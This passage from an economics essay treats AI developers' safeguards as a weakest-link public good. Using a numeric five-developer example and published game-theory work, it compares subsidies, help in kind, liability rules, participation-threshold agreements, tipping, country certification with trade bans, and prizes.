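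Raising the money is itself a summation problem. If the four split the 0.55 evenly, each pays 0.14 and gains 0.08. If one refuses, the other three can pay 0.18 each and still gain a little, while the one that refuses keeps its full gain of 0.22. If two refuse, the other two would have to pay 0.27 each, which is more than the deal is worth to them.

A cheaper contract makes this easier. The fifth developer would have made the first 0.69 units of effort anyway, and increasing its effort to 1.71 without help would leave it only 0.19 worse off. A single payment of slightly more than 0.19, due once it reaches 1.71, is enough. Any one of the other four would gain from paying this alone, although each would prefer that another did. As with a per-unit subsidy, the payer has to be able to check the work.

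Donors can give money or help in kind by doing some of the work themselves. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) analyzes both, and *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) explains how such models work. A gift of money changes what the recipient can afford, which may lead it to contribute more if its preferences differ sufficiently from the donor's. Money works even better if the recipient can supply the good more cheaply than the donor. Help in kind basically turns a weakest-link good into a summation good, because donors can add directly to the smallest contribution.

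For AI developers, help in kind looks better than an unconditional grant, which a developer could spend on more computing power instead of safeguards. In the example, the work also costs more when the fifth developer does it. If the others could work on its system for 0.1 a unit, they could supply the missing 1.02 units for about 0.10, while the fifth would spend 0.51. But free riding then returns, since a developer that expects others to build its safeguards can stop building its own.

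Donors may also misjudge who needs help. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, study contributors who don't know each other's costs. In their model, everybody benefits when even one contributor's likely costs fall, but they also give examples where transferring technology to a contributor is futile.

### Who should be liable

With a subsidy, the careful developers pay for the careless one. Liability can move the cost to the developer whose lack of effort caused the harm, but Varian shows that the right legal rule depends on how efforts combine.

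Under summation, he would make the contributor who can prevent failure most cheaply liable for everyone's losses. If one of the low-cost developers had to compensate the other four whenever the system failed, it would act as if safety were worth 5 to it instead of 1, and would supply the ideal 3.91 units. The other four would do nothing, since compensation would cover their losses. This is efficient because none of them could do the work more cheaply.

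The same rule would fail for a weakest-link good. A developer that expects full compensation for its losses has no reason to make any effort, and if it makes none, the level for everyone is zero. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of due care and only those who fall below it pay for the others' losses. If everyone meets the standard, each bears its own losses, so all still have a reason to prevent a failure.

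Suppose a court sets the standard at 1.71 units, and the fifth developer owes the other four a total of 4 if it falls short and the system fails. Meeting the standard leaves the fifth developer 0.19 worse off than before the court intervened, but ignoring the standard would leave it even worse off. On these numbers, it will comply even if it can't pay the full 4, as long as it has at least 0.47 to lose. A company with much less than that would rather risk bankruptcy.

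Varian notes that a negligence rule can also produce the right effort under summation, so it is the safer choice for a court that is unsure how efforts combine. The court would still need to set the right standard, which under summation would be 3.91 units of effort for one low-cost developer and none for the rest. A legal standard doesn't remove the poor equilibria of a weakest-link good, but it gives contributors an obvious level of effort to settle on.

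Courts also have to find out who caused the harm. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 had started its journey on another airline, and forensic experts took many months to trace the bag that held it (Kunreuther and Heal 2002, *Interdependent Security*). If a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private machine, investigators may never learn which model it was. Liability is therefore more promising for closed services, which can keep records, than for models whose weights anyone can download.

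Most victims of AI misuse are neither developers nor their customers, so the damages would have to go to outsiders. Developers now bear little of the harm, and paying damages would correct that, but full compensation could make victims less careful. A hospital that expects a developer to pay for any break-in has less reason to keep backups.

### Agreements that wait for enough members

Developers or governments might instead agree on a common level of effort. In Caparrós and Finus's model, each country first decides whether to join an agreement. The members then choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

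Identical countries don't need an agreement, because the best equilibrium is already best for all of them. If countries differ and cannot pay one another, every agreement that raises the lowest effort is unstable, because it would have to include the country that wants the least effort, and that country would do better outside. If members can pay one another, there is always at least one stable agreement that leaves every country better off than having none.

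That agreement can be small, as in the example of the five developers. Under Caparrós and Finus's definition, the only stable agreement that improves matters consists of the fifth developer and one of the other four. They would aim for 1.20 units and a success probability of 0.70. If all five joined, they would aim for a probability of 0.82, but if any low-cost member left, the rest would still aim for 0.80. The member that left would lose about 0.02 in safety, but it would get back about half of that through lower effort. It would also save its share of the payment to the fifth developer, about 0.05 if the four split it evenly.

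Caparrós and Finus find that an agreement is hardest to hold together when one contributor wants far less effort than the rest, as in this example. An agreement is easiest to hold together when most contributors want slightly less than the agreed level and one wants much more, because that one can pay the others. In the published version of their paper (2020), they also find that the conditions that make agreements stable tend to go with low gains from cooperation.

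A participation threshold can help by making the agreement void unless enough parties join. If the agreement requires all five developers, a low-cost developer that leaves returns the probability to 0.50. It would lose 0.22 to save 0.05, so it stays. But the threat to void the agreement may not be credible, because after one developer left, the other three would still gain by paying the fifth themselves, and the one that left might count on them to do so.

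A threshold of four out of five would fail for a strict weakest-link good. The four low-cost developers could bring the agreement into force and raise their effort to 1.71, but the fifth would stay at 0.69. The system would still work only half the time, and each of the four would have spent an extra 0.10 without making it safer. A threshold based on market share has the same flaw, because a developer with 1 per cent of the market may offer the one permissive model an attacker needs.

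The agreement has to include every developer whose system is capable enough to contribute to the harm in question, but not every AI company. It also has to admit new developers as their systems reach that level. When safety depends less strictly on the weakest developer, an agreement among four of five developers is useful from the start. Catching misusers is an example, if not all of them try other developers' systems.

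*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) proposes binding promises that depend on what others do. In a weakest-link game, each player promises to match the lowest effort among the others. A player can then commit to a high effort without the risk of being the only one to make it. When contributions add up, each player promises to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down.

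The second promise makes free riding self-defeating. Suppose four of five players make it and the fifth always gives nothing. If the four start at 10, each sees the others give an average of 7.5 and drops to 7. The average is then 5.25, so they drop to 5, and then to 3, 2, 1 and 0, at which point the free rider gets nothing either.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard suggest using smart contracts, computer programs that hold each player's deposit and spend it automatically according to the agreed rule. This would suit a fund for improving the weakest developer's safeguards, since a program can count deposits. Inspectors would still need to check promises about safety itself, because a program cannot determine whether a filter works. A promise to match the lowest effort would not help with the fifth developer either, because its costs would still keep it at 0.69.

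Developers can also announce their intentions without binding themselves, but the announcements have to be specific. Barbieri and Malueg show that communication can be useless if the available messages are too crude. A company that announces the share of attacks its safeguards must block gives its rivals more to match than one that promises to take safety seriously.

### Starting with the right few

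Kunreuther and Heal describe a situation in which a small intervention can change what everybody does. Two airlines must each decide whether to screen the bags that their own passengers check in. Screening costs 185 and prevents any bomb from getting in that way. Without it, an airline has a 20 per cent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of its own passengers' bags. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10 per cent chance that a bomb will arrive in a transferred bag, which airlines do not check. (Kunreuther and Heal chose unrealistically high risks to make the arithmetic clear.)

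If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected loss of 200, so it is worth paying 185 for. If the other doesn't, screening saves only 180, because a transferred bomb might destroy the plane anyway. Both airlines may therefore choose not to screen, leaving each with an expected loss of 280, although screening by both would cost each only 185. A subsidy of slightly more than 5 to one airline would fix this. That airline would screen whatever the other did, and the other would then screen without a subsidy.

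*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the idea to airlines that differ. In its example with three airlines, screening costs two of them 85 each but is worth only about 71 to each if nobody else screens. The third airline passes on much more risk than they do. Once it screens, screening becomes worth at least 90 to each of the other two, so both adopt it, which economists call tipping.

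When each contributor's lapses endanger all the others equally, the smallest group that can tip the rest consists of those who impose the most risk. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that this group is also the cheapest to persuade, which is a reason to approach the riskiest contributors first. The 2026 accord began with companies that were willing to sign, and they may not be the riskiest.

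Tipping works on contributors who hold back because others do, but not on a firm that would refuse even if everyone else were careful. Heal and Kunreuther say someone outside the firm has to change its choice, for example with a tax. The fifth developer is such a firm, at least for any effort above 0.69.

Airlines also have a stronger motive to screen than AI developers have to restrict their models. Terrorists turn to the airlines that do not screen, which gives those airlines more reason to start. Criminals likewise turn to permissive AI models, but the developers of those models suffer little of the damage. Tipping is more promising where a lapse hurts the developer or its customers, as when outsiders hijack an AI agent or steal a model's weights.

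### Shutting out those who do not comply

Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that don't. This would protect members immediately, since unscreened bags would no longer reach their planes, and the other airlines would lose business. If AI developers refuse to deal with a careless rival, the rival also loses business, but the developers aren't protected, because its model stays in use.

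*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, after checking whether each country's oversight meets agreed minimum standards. Other countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialized chips to those countries. The proposal borrows from the bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping, and from the FATF, though the FATF's grey-listing works mainly through banks' reactions rather than trade bans.

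Certifying countries has an advantage for weakest-link goods, because a country has to supervise every developer on its territory, including future ones. National regulators would deal with the companies, so international inspectors would be less likely to leak trade secrets. Countries without enough trained staff could ask the new organization to monitor companies for them.

Trade bans have a free-rider problem of their own, since every country would like the others to give up the trade. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification, which they say "reverses the typical collective-action problem of international enforcement". If turning away uncertified goods cost a country 1 a year and losing its own certification cost it 5, it would rather enforce the ban, and could safely stop only if many other countries stopped too.

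One proposal is for a small group of countries to start an agreement and admit others later. This can work if outsiders want access to the group's market, because the threat of exclusion then gives them a reason to join. Until all the capable countries have joined, however, the agreement fails as a weakest-link safeguard, because its members are no safer from the models of those still outside.

An import ban makes it more expensive for a developer to be lax. Chip controls make it harder to build a model capable of serious harm, so they could work even on a developer that doesn't care about foreign customers. But Trager and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than building it. Once a developer has published a capable model, neither restriction does much to stop people using it.

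### Prizes and small clubs

For best-shot and better-shot goods, having fewer contributors can be better. Arce and Sandler show this with three players, each of whom can give up to two units at a cost of 2 per unit. In their better-shot example, the players' total gain is 22 if two of them give two units each and the third gives nothing, but 21 if all three give two units. The last two units cost more than they are worth. In a weaker-link example with the same costs, the total gain is 28.5 if all three give two units, but 16 if one gives nothing.

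Governments that want a reliable measure of what AI models can do might therefore fund two or three strong evaluators and let everyone else use the results. They would still have to agree on who does the work. Arce and Sandler's example is peacekeeping, where countries can agree beforehand that those nearest to a crisis will take the lead. Evaluators could likewise agree in advance how to divide the testing of new models, perhaps by type of risk.

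A prize suits a discovery better, especially when nobody knows which approach will succeed. If three teams try different methods and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 per cent. If all three depend on the same idea, that chance may stay at 30 per cent, and a funder would do better to give one team enough money to do the work well. Prizes also favor organizations that can afford to do the work without winning, so small teams may need grants first.

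A prize can also give a developer a reason to publish what it has already found. In an earlier example, a safety method was worth 4 to each of five developers, but publishing it would cost the discoverer 6 in lost sales, so it kept the method secret. A prize of slightly more than 2, paid only on publication, would make publishing worthwhile for the discoverer and bring the five developers benefits worth 20 in total.

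A laggard matters much less here, because if one laboratory cannot make a discovery or won't try, the funder can pay another. But a prize does not make careless developers use the winning method, and evaluators still need each developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Adoption and access for testing therefore still depend on the laggard and need different remedies.

### Cannot, will not and profits from laxity

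Suppose first that the fifth developer wants better safeguards but has no money or staff for them. Help in kind suits it best. Liability could bankrupt it, and excluding it from markets would leave it with even less money for safety. An agreement that takes effect only once this developer meets the common standard might never take effect unless the other members pay for the work.

Letting such a developer fail is sometimes better. If the fifth developer withdrew its system, the other four could reach a success probability of 0.90 without paying any subsidy, compared with 0.82 if they subsidized it. Subsidizing it is worthwhile only if its products do enough good to justify the lower safety and the expense. Closing the company would not help if it had already published a dangerous model.

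A developer that could comply but sees no reason to is in a better bargaining position. If an agreement requires its participation, it can threaten to stay out, and the other four would pay up to 0.87 rather than lose the deal. Complying leaves it only 0.19 worse off, so most of a payment that large would be profit. Liability and market exclusion improve the others' position by penalizing refusal. With a strict enough penalty for falling short, the developer would comply without any payment.

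The hardest case is a developer that attracts customers by being lax. Suppose the fifth developer gains business worth 0.3 for each unit its effort falls below the others'. Each unit of effort now costs it 0.8, including lost business, so it stops at 0.22 and the system works only 20 per cent of the time. The subsidy needed to raise its effort to 1.71 increases from 0.55 to 1.06. The other four would be paying it partly to give up customers it could otherwise take from them.

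It would be cheaper to remove the advantage of offering a more permissive product. If a standard applies to every developer that sells in a market, customers there cannot switch to a more permissive one. The standard would do little about a developer that earns its money elsewhere or gives its model away to gain users. Preventing that developer from publishing a dangerous model would require action before it had one, through its government or its chip supply. Making an agreement take effect only once enough parties join would not help, because this developer does best when everyone else is bound and it is not.

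The common objection that subsidies reward laxity is partly right in these cases. If the four low-cost developers split the cost of the full subsidy of 0.55, all five developers end up with the same payoff of 0.51. Being good at safety then gives a developer no advantage, and a capable one might neglect its safeguards or exaggerate its costs in the hope of being paid.

The smaller payment, made only once the work is complete, removes most of the reward because it leaves the fifth developer barely better off than before. A capable developer could still pretend to need help. Lending filters and engineers instead of giving money discourages this better, because a company that already has good ones gains little from borrowing more.

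Refusing all subsidies would also have a drawback. Where safety depends on the weakest contributor, the four careful developers gain more from helping the fifth than they spend, whether or not it deserves the help. To discourage others from waiting for the same offer, a government or an industry body could provide tools and training until a fixed date and then enforce the standard. This would give developers that lacked the means time to improve, and those holding out for a larger payment would no longer benefit from waiting.
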